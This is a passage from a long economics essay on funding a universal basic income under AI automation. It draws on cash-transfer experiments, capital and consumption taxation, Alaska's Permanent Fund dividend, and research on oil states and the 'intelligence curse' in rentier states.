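Two years of payments at $0.75 a day come to about $550, so the lump sum was worth roughly as much as the short-term payments. When the researchers surveyed the two monthly groups after about two years, both had received the same amount of money at the same times and differed only in what they expected to receive next.

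None of the payments made people work less overall. In villages with a basic income, people moved out of wage labour, mostly on other people's farms, and into working for themselves. The long-term payments and the lump sum both led to many new businesses, such as small shops, and to higher profits. The short-term payments had a much smaller effect, even though they had delivered as much cash as the long-term ones. The monthly payments, however, improved people's mental health more than the lump sum did, possibly because a family that gets $500 per adult in one payment has to make a big decision at once.

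Starting a shop takes a large sum, and banks rarely lend to poor villagers. The lump sum provided that money directly, while people with long-term payments raised it through savings clubs. Suppose 20 neighbours each put in $10 a month and take turns receiving the whole $200. The person who goes first gets the equivalent of nearly nine months of basic income at once, but the club works only if she keeps paying for the remaining 19 months. A neighbour with ten more years of guaranteed income can safely be let in, because she can promise to do that. Someone whose payments are about to stop is a worse risk, and has more reason to save the money for when they end.

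A long guarantee also makes failure less dangerous. During the coronavirus pandemic, Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients lost the extra business income they had gained, but went hungry less often than people in the comparison villages. They could take a risk because a failed shop would not leave them without food. The claims processor can borrow against future wages, and the Kenyan can join a savings club, because other people expect their incomes to continue.

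How long payments last makes a large difference to their value. At a 4 per cent return, a permanent $12,000 a year is worth as much as $300,000 in savings. Three years of the same payments are worth about $33,000, and living off the return on that sum indefinitely would provide only $1,330 a year. Participants in the OpenResearch study used nearly all of the money as it arrived. Economists often assume that people instead spread a temporary gain over their whole lives, and if the participants had done that, the study would greatly understate how much permanent payments would reduce work. A permanent payment might lead more of them to leave work for good, but the Kenyan results suggest that it might also lead more of them to carry out their plans.

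A German experiment gives a rough check on the American findings about work. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, studied a little over 100 people who received €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients worked about as many hours as the comparison group, around 40 a week, saved a good part of the money and were more satisfied with their lives. They were single adults on low to middle incomes, and most already had full-time jobs, whereas the American sample was poorer and included many parents. With so few recipients, the study could have missed a fall in hours as small as the American one. Still, mass resignation looks unlikely at payments of this size.

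### What no experiment has tested

Recipients in these experiments could still earn money. An American who regretted quitting a job could find another, and nobody had to fear that paid work would disappear before the payments ended. No researcher has tested unconditional cash on people whose labour had lost its value. Those people would depend on the payments for all their income. Being able to refuse a job would hardly matter because no one would offer them one, and whoever made the payments would have the power over them that employers have now.

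The American payments were also tiny relative to the economy. OpenResearch's larger payments cost $12 million a year. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) cites an estimate of $3.1 trillion a year, or about 11 per cent of GDP, for giving every American adult the same amount. Giving a thousand tenants more money didn't lead landlords in Dallas and Chicago to raise rents, but giving it to every tenant might. The Kenyan villages are better evidence on this point, since the payments there were large relative to local incomes. But foreign donors provided the money, so nobody in Kenya was taxed to fund it.

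Vivalt and colleagues estimate that $1 of public money spent on such payments gives recipients roughly $1 of benefit, because working a little less reduces their taxes only slightly. Under full automation, nobody's work would be worth much, so the Treasury would lose little revenue when people stopped working. The usual objection to a basic income, that people would work less, would then be much weaker, but funding it would be much harder.

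### Taxes when wages shrink

Modern governments raise most of their revenue by taxing wages and consumption. If labour's share of income were 5 per cent, even a 100 per cent tax on wages would raise at most 5 per cent of national income, less than half of the 11 per cent needed. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore expect governments to rely first on consumption taxes and only later on capital taxes.

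Their reason is that a steady tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn a return of 20 per cent. With a 25 per cent tax on purchases, she can buy $80 worth of goods now or $96 worth next year, which is still 20 per cent more. If the government instead takes half of her return, she can buy $100 worth now or $110 worth next year, which is only 10 per cent more. When growth comes mainly from accumulating capital, as it would under full automation, anything that discourages saving also slows growth.

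Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for economic rents, meaning returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. If a company would build a data centre for a 10 per cent return and gets 40 per cent, a government can tax the extra 30 points without stopping the project. In practice, rents are hard to tell from luck. An investor who puts equal sums into five risky projects and loses everything on one of them has to earn 37.5 per cent on each of the other four to make 10 per cent overall.

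A consumption tax also takes a smaller share of income from the rich, who spend less of what they earn. The two investors from the discussion of savings both earn 20 per cent a year. The household with $100,000 spends $15,000 of its $20,000 return, and a 25 per cent tax on purchases takes $3,000 of that, or 15 per cent of its income. The investor with $10 million spends $200,000 of her $2 million return and pays $40,000 in tax, or 2 per cent. With an equal payment to everyone, the system as a whole would still help the poor, but it would do little to slow the growth of the largest fortunes. Trammell and Patel add that if the rich expect lower taxes later, they can put off spending until then.

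Because of this gap, a tax on human consumption would fail if the biggest savers were AI systems, as in the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, since those systems would buy nothing that the tax covers. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI systems to harvesting a forest, because whatever people take now can't keep growing. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. If the capital grew by 20 per cent a year, the tax would take a fifth of the growth. A government might not be able to collect this tax from AI systems that ran most of the economy, and that problem is probably harder than choosing the rate.

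### Why the payment has to follow capital income

A fixed payment that looks generous today would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. If it stayed at $12,000 while the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, it would fall from 11 per cent of GDP to 1.8 per cent after 10 years and 0.3 per cent after 20. If machines made food and clothes much cheaper, recipients could still buy more of both each year, but they would be looking for homes in a market where average income had risen 38-fold.

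The payment therefore needs to rise with some economic measure. If it followed an index of average wages, which the United States uses to set people's first Social Security pension, it could stagnate or fall while the economy grew rapidly. Tying it to consumer prices would keep recipients at their old standard of living while everyone else's rose. Growiec and colleagues conclude that under full automation the payment has to follow capital income, because nearly all income would go to capital. If capital receives 40 per cent of income at first, a payment of 11 per cent of GDP takes 27.5 per cent of capital income. Keeping that percentage fixed would raise the payment towards 27.5 per cent of GDP as capital's share of income approached 100 per cent.

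Such a payment would fall whenever profits did, so people with nothing else to live on would need a reserve fund or a guaranteed minimum. Owners would also do better if the payment rose more slowly than their profits, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for that. If capital income grew by 20 per cent a year and the payment by 15 per cent, the payment's share of capital income would halve in about 16 years, even if no legislature voted to cut or repeal the payment.

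The kind of capital that governments tax matters too. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might raise a lot of money at first, when a few companies sell scarce AI services. But Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run, and payments funded by the tax would shrink with it. The AI Futures Project has instead proposed selling permits to build robots and computing hardware, and sharing the revenue among citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because companies pay before they build anything.

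### How capable AI would have to be

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before profits from it could pay for a basic income, even if no new jobs appeared. The answer comes from a budget equation:

B/Y = Θ(1 − c)R

Here B/Y is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of capital income the public receives through taxes or ownership, and c is the fraction lost to operating costs. R is capital's share of national income. It rises with γ, the productivity of AI relative to pre-AI automation. With Nayebi's figures for the American economy, R is roughly 0.14 × γ^1.5.

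Suppose the public gets a third of capital income and operating costs take half of that. To fund a payment of 11 per cent of GDP, capital's share has to be

R = 0.11 ÷ (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.66

or 66 per cent of national income. AI then has to be about 2.8 times as productive as earlier automation, which Nayebi rounds to 3.

Nayebi's better-known result is that AI would need to be only 5 to 6 times as productive if the public share stayed at 14.5 per cent, about the effective rate of US corporate tax. This cannot be right. With half lost to costs, the same equation gives R = 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.5), or about 152 per cent, and owners of capital can't receive more than all of the country's income. Even if they received all of it, the public would get only 7.25 per cent of GDP. Nayebi's estimates that AI could reach the threshold between 2028 and 2052 depend on this case, so they don't hold either. The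 equation does show that no amount of progress in AI can make up for a public share that is too small. With these costs, the public would need at least 22 per cent of capital income even under full automation.

The threshold of 3 is also uncertain. Setting γ to 1 implies that capital received about 14 per cent of income before AI, but Trammell and Patel put its historical share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent. A higher initial share would make the payment affordable sooner. Nayebi also assumes that machines can do only 42 per cent of tasks, so most kinds of work would still need people and many recipients would still have wages.

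Nayebi finds that a basic income is easier to fund if a monopoly or a few large firms supply the AI, because they make bigger profits for the government to tax. Most of the advantage disappears once there are more than about five firms. The trade-off is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about autonomy, because citizens would get a larger payment but face higher prices and have fewer suppliers to choose from, and their government would depend on the profits of the companies it was supposed to regulate.

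### Capital that can leave

Even a well-designed tax on capital raises little if the capital moves abroad. People care much more about which country they live in than about where their investments are. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital more lightly than wages, and they expect full automation to make capital even more mobile.

An investor can avoid a tax by putting her new investment in another country, without moving her existing factories. Suppose she has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. With a return of 5 per cent, it takes more than eight years for her capital in the low-tax country to become twice that in the high-tax one. At 20 per cent it takes a little over two years, and at 100 per cent less than one. The shift is faster if machines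 wear out or become obsolete quickly, because the capital she leaves behind soon loses its value.

Companies today need workers, so they can't easily move to a place without people who have the right skills. Robot factories could run almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, where no government collects taxes. Tax havens now have small economies because they have small populations, so larger countries can pressure them with little harm to themselves. If growth depended only on capital, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them economically or militarily.

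Governments could tax things that can't move, such as land and data centres. Growiec and colleagues point out that existing meters already record how much electricity a data centre uses. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of income, so even taking all of that income would fund less than half of Nayebi's payment. A consumption tax applies where people shop, and most people won't emigrate to avoid it, wherever their robots are. It would therefore be the easiest large tax for one country to collect on its own, at least until AI systems or a few very rich savers held most of the capital and spent little of what they earned.

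After that, countries would have to agree on a common tax. Trammell and Patel hope AI could help by detecting cheats and making threats of punishment credible, but they call this hope tenuous. A country with little capital of its own would be in the weakest position. Its citizens would need a share of the taxes that other governments collected, and would have no vote in the countries deciding whether to keep paying.

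## A dividend from public wealth: the Alaska Permanent Fund

A government that already owns capital can pay people from the returns without taxing anyone. Alaska set up an investment fund in 1976 and has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982, which makes it the longest test of an income from shared wealth. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. That autumn each eligible resident received $1,200, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), and $200 of that was a one-off energy payment.

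### How the fund works

Alaska owns the land under its largest oilfields, so oil companies pay it royalties as well as taxes. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 per cent of royalties and similar mineral income into a permanent fund. The rest of the royalties and all the oil taxes still go into the ordinary budget. According to Winfree (2017) in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the leading court case on the dividend, Alaskans wanted the amendment in order to save something for later generations and to keep politicians from wasting the money that was about to arrive.

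The state-owned Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation invests the fund under trustees appointed by the governor. Its targets for the latest financial year were 32 per cent in public shares, 20 per cent in bonds, 18 per cent in private equity and 11 per cent in real estate, with the rest in smaller categories. Oil royalties now add little to the fund. In the year to June 2026, they brought in $535 million, while investments earned $10.1 billion, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

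Alaskans therefore moved out of a single resource much earlier than British landowners moved out of farmland. Through the fund they also own part of many private companies that small savers could not invest in. But a diversified fund can still miss much of a boom. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) shows that the fund earned 9.6 per cent a year in the three years to December 2025, while a simple index of shares and bonds earned 13.8 per cent. The chief investment officer attributed the weaker recent results mainly to the fund's holding relatively few expensive technology shares. Over ten years the fund beat the index by about one percentage point a year.

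### From a formula to a yearly decision

In 1980, the legislature originally planned to pay every adult $50 for each year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A resident of 20 years would have received $1,000 and a recent arrival $50. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982 because it treated residents unequally, and the legislature switched to equal payments for everyone, including children.

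After a flat $1,000 in the first year, the dividend followed a formula. The state added up the fund's net income over the last five financial years, took 21 per cent of the total, set aside half of that for dividends and divided it by the number of eligible people:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (five years' income) ÷ (eligible residents)

If the fund earned $22 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,850. Using five years of income softened the effect of a bad year in the markets but prolonged it. The payment fell every year from 2000 to 2005, by more than half in total.

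The formula is still law, but politicians have not followed it since 2016. A 2018 law limits what the state can take from the fund each year to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years. For the financial year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the limit $4.0 billion. The legislature divides this money between dividends and public services as it likes. In 2023 and 2024 it gave a quarter to dividends, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). A quarter would have meant about $1,600 per person in 2026. The $1,000 dividend that lawmakers chose, not counting the energy payment, used only about 15 per cent.

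The table draws on the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* for the years up to 2024.

| Year | Payment per person | How the state arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | Flat amount |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Formula |
| 2005 | $846 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Budget vote |
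| 2022 | $3,284 | Budget vote, with an energy payment |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Budget vote, with a $298 energy payment |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Budget vote |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Budget vote, with a $200 energy payment |

Someone who collected every dividend from 1982 to 2024 received $52,831, an average of about $1,230 a year. Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so the first dividend of $1,000 bought far more than the same sum does now. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent.

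### The veto and the court

Oil prices crashed in the mid-2010s and left Alaska with a budget deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends under the formula, but Governor Bill Walker used a line-item veto to cut this to $696 million. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote, but it did not hold one. Each resident received about half the amount set by the formula.

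Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue permanently for one purpose, because its drafters wanted each spending programme to compete for money every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund. It also put the fund's income into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically, without a budget vote or veto.

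The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that the exception covers money going into the fund but not money coming out. The judges found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to give up yearly control of the income, and they thought such a large change would have caused some public argument. They declined to weigh the merits of the dividend. Legislators had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently in case a court took this view, but for more than three decades the vote had looked like a formality.

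### What the constitution protects

The fund has two accounts with very different legal protection. The principal consists of royalty deposits, other permanent deposits and the gains on them that the fund has not yet realised by selling. It stood at $73.8 billion in June 2026, and spending it requires a constitutional amendment, which takes two thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters. The other $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, which receives the fund's realised income. A simple majority of legislators can spend the reserve on anything.

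Inflation can erode even the principal. Legislators are supposed to transfer enough from the earnings reserve each year to offset it, but they approved no transfer for the year to June 2026, when about $1.5 billion was needed. But if the reserve ran out, the state could pay no dividend from the fund, however large the principal was.

The trustees want to merge the fund's accounts and cap the yearly draw. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation says this would extend constitutional protection to 95 per cent of the fund and guarantee a reliable draw. But the legislature would still decide how much of the draw went to residents, so the reform would protect the fund much better than the dividend.

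### Effects on work, poverty and spending

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on jobs in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Since every Alaskan gets the dividend, they had no comparison group inside the state, so they built one from a weighted mix of other states that resembled Alaska before 1982. They used a national household survey to follow both until 2014. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

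This looks better than the OpenResearch result, where $1,000 a month lowered employment by 4.1 points. The Alaskan payment is much smaller, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu suggest another reason for the difference. When a whole state receives money, people spend some of it in local shops and restaurants, which then hire. An experiment with recipients scattered among millions of other people would miss this effect. With only one state to study, and an unusual one that depends on oil, the method could easily miss a modest fall in employment. The hiring effect would also weaken under full automation, since busier restaurants could add robots instead of hiring people.

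The dividend reduces poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage compared family incomes with and without it, and estimated in 2016 that it lifted between 15,000 and 25,000 people, or 2 to 3 per cent of the population, above the poverty line each year. Cash matters most in remote villages, where heating oil and groceries are expensive and people may need a snowmobile for hunting. *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) describes a single mother in Fairbanks whose family received $3,000 from three dividends and spent $2,600 of it on a delivery of heating fuel.

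Economists disagree about whether Alaskans spend more when the dividend arrives. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) found in government survey data that they did not spend noticeably more, as expected of people who know the money is coming. Lorenz Kueng (2018) used better data, individual transactions from users of a personal-finance website, and found that they spent about 25 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services within three months. The richest spent more than half, even though they had plenty of money in the bank. Kueng argues that the dividend is too small relative to their incomes for careful planning to be worth the trouble.

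Paying everyone on the same day also has a drawback. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer (2020) found that police in Anchorage recorded 14 per cent more incidents involving alcohol or drugs on the day after payment and 10 per cent more over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 per cent. Smaller monthly payments might avoid some of the harm.

None of this research can show whether a dividend lets people refuse a bad job, because the dividend has never been large enough. A $1,000 dividend covers a little over three weeks on the frugal budget of $15,000 a year from the earlier discussion of savings.

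### Why voters defended the dividend but not its size

Supporters of the dividend hoped that residents who received a cheque would watch over the fund, and they seem to have been right. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for government, and about 83 per cent said no. No legislature since has abolished the payment.

Cutting the dividend is much easier than passing a new tax. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has had no statewide general tax since, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska governor debuts fiscal plan, including statewide sales tax and guaranteed PFD* (2026). When oil revenue fell, Walker also proposed an income tax and higher oil taxes, but the Miami Herald reported that these stalled because legislators feared a backlash from voters and the industry. A new tax requires a new law, whereas legislators can reduce the dividend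 in a budget they have to pass anyway and spend the savings on schools, roads and police, which voters also want. By the corporation's count, the fund now provides more than 66 per cent of the state's annual revenue, so any increase in the dividend has to come out of something else.

The people with the most to lose from a smaller dividend do not have the most influence. Paying $1,000 in 2026 instead of the roughly $3,600 due under the formula costs a family of four about $10,400. That is 21 per cent of an income of $50,000 and 2 per cent of an income of $500,000. An income tax that raised the same money would take far more from the richer family, so that family has good reason to prefer the cut. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, compares the payment with the property income that better-off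 Americans already have. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of US households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends and rent, and the middle fifth about $1,300.

Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising a full dividend, but legislators did not pay one in any of his eight years. His last budget proposal, in December 2025, included a full dividend and would have spent about half of the state's remaining savings, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy’s proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025). In January 2026, he proposed a seasonal sales tax to help balance the budget and a new constitutional formula that would give residents half of the yearly draw from 2028. In *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (2026), the Alaska Governor's Office complained that debate over how much of the dividend to take consumed each session.

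The 2026 session went the same way. In April the House voted 21 to 19 for a $1,500 dividend. By May the proposal was $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, and this version passed the House 21 to 19 and the Senate 17 to 3 (KTOO, 2026). The extra $200 came from oil revenue, which had risen because of the war between the United States and Iran, according to KSTK (2026).

In June, during another unsuccessful run for governor, Walker proposed to end the argument for good by giving each resident a final $10,000 and then closing the programme, Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. At a 4 per cent return, $1,000 a year for ever is worth $25,000, so $10,000 was little for anyone who planned to stay and expected the dividend to continue. It might have suited the elderly, people about to leave the state, or anyone who thought legislators would soon cut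 the payment to nothing. According to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker’s $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*, Walker would have put the question to the next year's dividend applicants and asked the legislature to act if a majority agreed. Present residents could then have taken cash in return for ending a payment that would otherwise have gone to Alaskans not yet born.

### A national payment in the Marshall Islands

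The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people, began a similar payment in November 2025. Every resident citizen receives about $200 a quarter, or $800 a year. The money comes from a trust fund set up under the country's Compact of Free Association with the United States, which partly reflects American nuclear tests in the islands in the 1940s and 1950s. The fund held more than $1.3 billion when the payments started, and the United States had committed another $500 million through 2027.

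At $800 each, the payments cost at most about $34 million a year, or 2.6 per cent of the fund. Good investment returns could cover that indefinitely, but the government also relies on the fund for public services, so the islands may eventually face Alaska's choice between funding schools and sending cheques. The payment is universal but far too small to count as a basic income. It is also weaker than Alaska's dividend because the wealth behind it came largely from the United States government, and the islanders cannot vote in American elections.

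### What a resident holds

Alaskans do not need to know anything about investing to benefit from the fund, because professionals choose the assets and residents only have to fill in a form each year. Nobody can inherit a larger claim, so a baby born in a poor village gets the same dividend as a banker's child. Privately owned shares, by contrast, would pass mostly from rich parents to rich children.

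But the resident owns nothing she could use as capital. She cannot sell her $124,000 portion of the fund, borrow against it or leave it to her children, and she loses the dividend if she moves out of Alaska. She has no shareholder's vote on what the fund buys. Since 1992, state law has barred people from signing future dividends over to anyone except government agencies, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. This protects her from swindlers who offer cash today for ten years of payments, but since 1998 creditors have been able to take up to 80 per cent of a dividend to collect on a court judgment.

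The dividend belongs to the resident who receives it, and she can turn it into property by investing it. A parent who invested $1,000 a year at a 5 per cent return would have about $28,000 by the time her child turned 18, but few families who need the dividend for heating fuel can save it.

An Osage headright is a stronger claim than Alaska's dividend, because its owner can leave it to heirs and the Osage received compensation when they sued over mismanagement. Alaskans sued over half a dividend and lost, because the constitution gave them no right to one. Their protection is their vote, and in November 2026 they elected a new governor, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins (Stone, 2026, *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor*). He and the next legislature will decide how much each resident gets in 2027, and they can legally set the amount at zero.

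## States that do not depend on their citizens' work: the Gulf monarchies and Norway

Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut their dividend. Some writers on AI think votes carry weight only because governments need the voters' work. In their view, if governments stopped needing that work, people would gradually lose their say in politics, and nothing would then protect their dividends or basic incomes. Oil states offer a partial test. Many are rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from assets and hardly have to tax what citizens earn. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia give their citizens a comfortable living but few political rights. Norway also has a great deal of oil, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world.

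### From a government's revenue to its incentives

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse". A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts honest and let people start businesses. These policies also make citizens harder to coerce, because educated people with some money can organise and make demands.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, which raises her later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $6,000 a year, or $240,000 in total. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $1,000 a year, it gets back only $12,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would close its schools. Parents without wages could not pay for human teachers, even if they still preferred them.

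Government revenue would then come mostly from companies that make or use AI. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The more a government relies, as Saudi Arabia's does, on revenue that doesn't come from its citizens' work, the less it loses by neglecting them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it cannot run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom every oil state still employs.

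*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a greedy ruler or a sudden takeover by AI. People influence the state deliberately, for example by voting, but also because it cannot run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it. It works through the security forces and the law as well as taxes.

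A government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. Officials and judges also use their judgement to soften the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the rules, the law might become too complicated for people to use in their own defence.

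Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI anyway, because those that kept relying on people would fall behind rival states. For a while this could look like very good government, with less crime and corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

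The argument about revenue is incomplete. Elected governments also want to win elections, and voters without wages would have strong reason to demand a share of the profits from AI. To conclude that people would lose their incomes, one must also show that elections stop constraining a government that does not depend on its citizens' work. The evidence for that comes mainly from oil states.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

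Most Kuwaiti citizens with jobs work for the government, which pays well and rarely dismisses anyone. Citizens pay no income tax, and the state provides free schools and health care, cheap electricity and fuel, and help with housing. It also tops up the pay of citizens who take private jobs. In 2011 the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and more than a year of free staple foods. Saudi Arabia has less oil per person, but in the mid-2010s about two thirds of its working citizens were on the public payroll. These jobs are partly a way of handing out oil money, since many offices employ more people than they need.

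A Kuwaiti with such a job has a good income and can refuse any private employer. But she depends on the state for her salary, her electricity and perhaps her house, and has little say over it. For decades Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf, whose members could question ministers and force them out. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament and bans political parties. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher, Muhammad al-Ghamdi, to death over posts on social media. A later ruling reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison.

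The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016. That September, Saudi Arabia cancelled bonuses and allowances for state employees, but it restored them seven months later. In 2018 it introduced a 5 per cent tax on purchases and cash payments to poorer households. When oil prices crashed again in 2020, the government tripled the tax and ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals, about $270. Kuwait still had a working parliament in 2016, and its members accepted higher electricity prices only after exempting citizens' homes. Saudis had no such parliament, but the king's retreat over the allowances suggests that a ruler can fear discontent even among people whose taxes he does not need.

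All these benefits depend on citizenship, which the government can revoke. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government says it is correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality. One set of decrees in June covered 2,192 people, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026). The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) lists a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar, among those affected in October, so private wealth does not prevent revocation. In August the government approved changes that take political rights from naturalised citizens and widen the grounds for revocation, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026).

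About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, from cleaning to engineering. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, and for many years most migrants needed that employer's permission to change jobs. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia have relaxed the rules, but domestic workers have gained the least. In 2016 Kuwait set a monthly minimum wage of 60 dinars (about $200) for them.

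Skilled migrants can also be expelled. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and civil servants. Roughly half fled during the occupation. Afterwards, Kuwait forced out most of the rest because the Palestinian leadership had sided with Iraq.

Political leverage in the Gulf depends on more than work. Kuwait's economy would stop without its migrants and could do without many of its citizens, yet the migrants have fewer rights and much lower pay. Employers can replace any migrant from a large pool of applicants abroad, and the state can deport anyone who tries to organise a strike. Being useful gives people political leverage only if they are hard to replace. Citizens get their share of the country's wealth because they belong to a group that the ruling family wants to keep loyal, but the ruling family can decide who belongs.

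### Why some oil rulers share the money

Some oil-rich autocrats share much more of the money with their citizens than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each country's ruler had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, cites Oman and Saudi Arabia as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to believe given the Omani figures.

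In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. They assume that a ruler with oil would rather keep the money, and that he pays for schools and clinics when an organised movement might otherwise win enough support to overthrow him. Oman's sultans, for example, faced a Marxist-led rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. A ruler without oil may feel the same pressure, but spending on clinics leaves him less money for soldiers.

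Eibl and Hertog tested this by comparing countries around the world that faced such a movement with similar ones that did not. In oil-rich countries that faced one, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher 15 years after the threat began, and health care and education were more equal. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. They found no comparable benefit in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted to secede rather than take over the government.

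On this account, the Omani government gave its citizens clinics because they might have overthrown it, whether or not it needed their work. Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that it would hold in an AI economy. A ruler who has bought people off can go back to repression, and AI surveillance and armed drones could defeat a rebellion before it became dangerous. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which automation and repression are complements. Eibl and Hertog, however, expect welfare programmes to be hard to reverse, because cuts give a ruler's opponents something to rally around.

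### Whether oil weakens democracy

Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known statistical case that oil harms democracy. In 2001 he reported, from data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. The usual explanation is that oil revenue weakens demands for a say in government by letting rulers keep taxes low and spending high, and that it lets them pay the army well enough to suppress any remaining opposition.

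Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can mislead. A badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed, or something earlier in its history may explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its resource income changed, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the country. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also judged that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

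In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only for the years before about 1980. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data could show little about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, with the largest wave of seizures between 1973 and 1976. The theory is about what oil money does to governments, so one would expect an effect only after they had the money.

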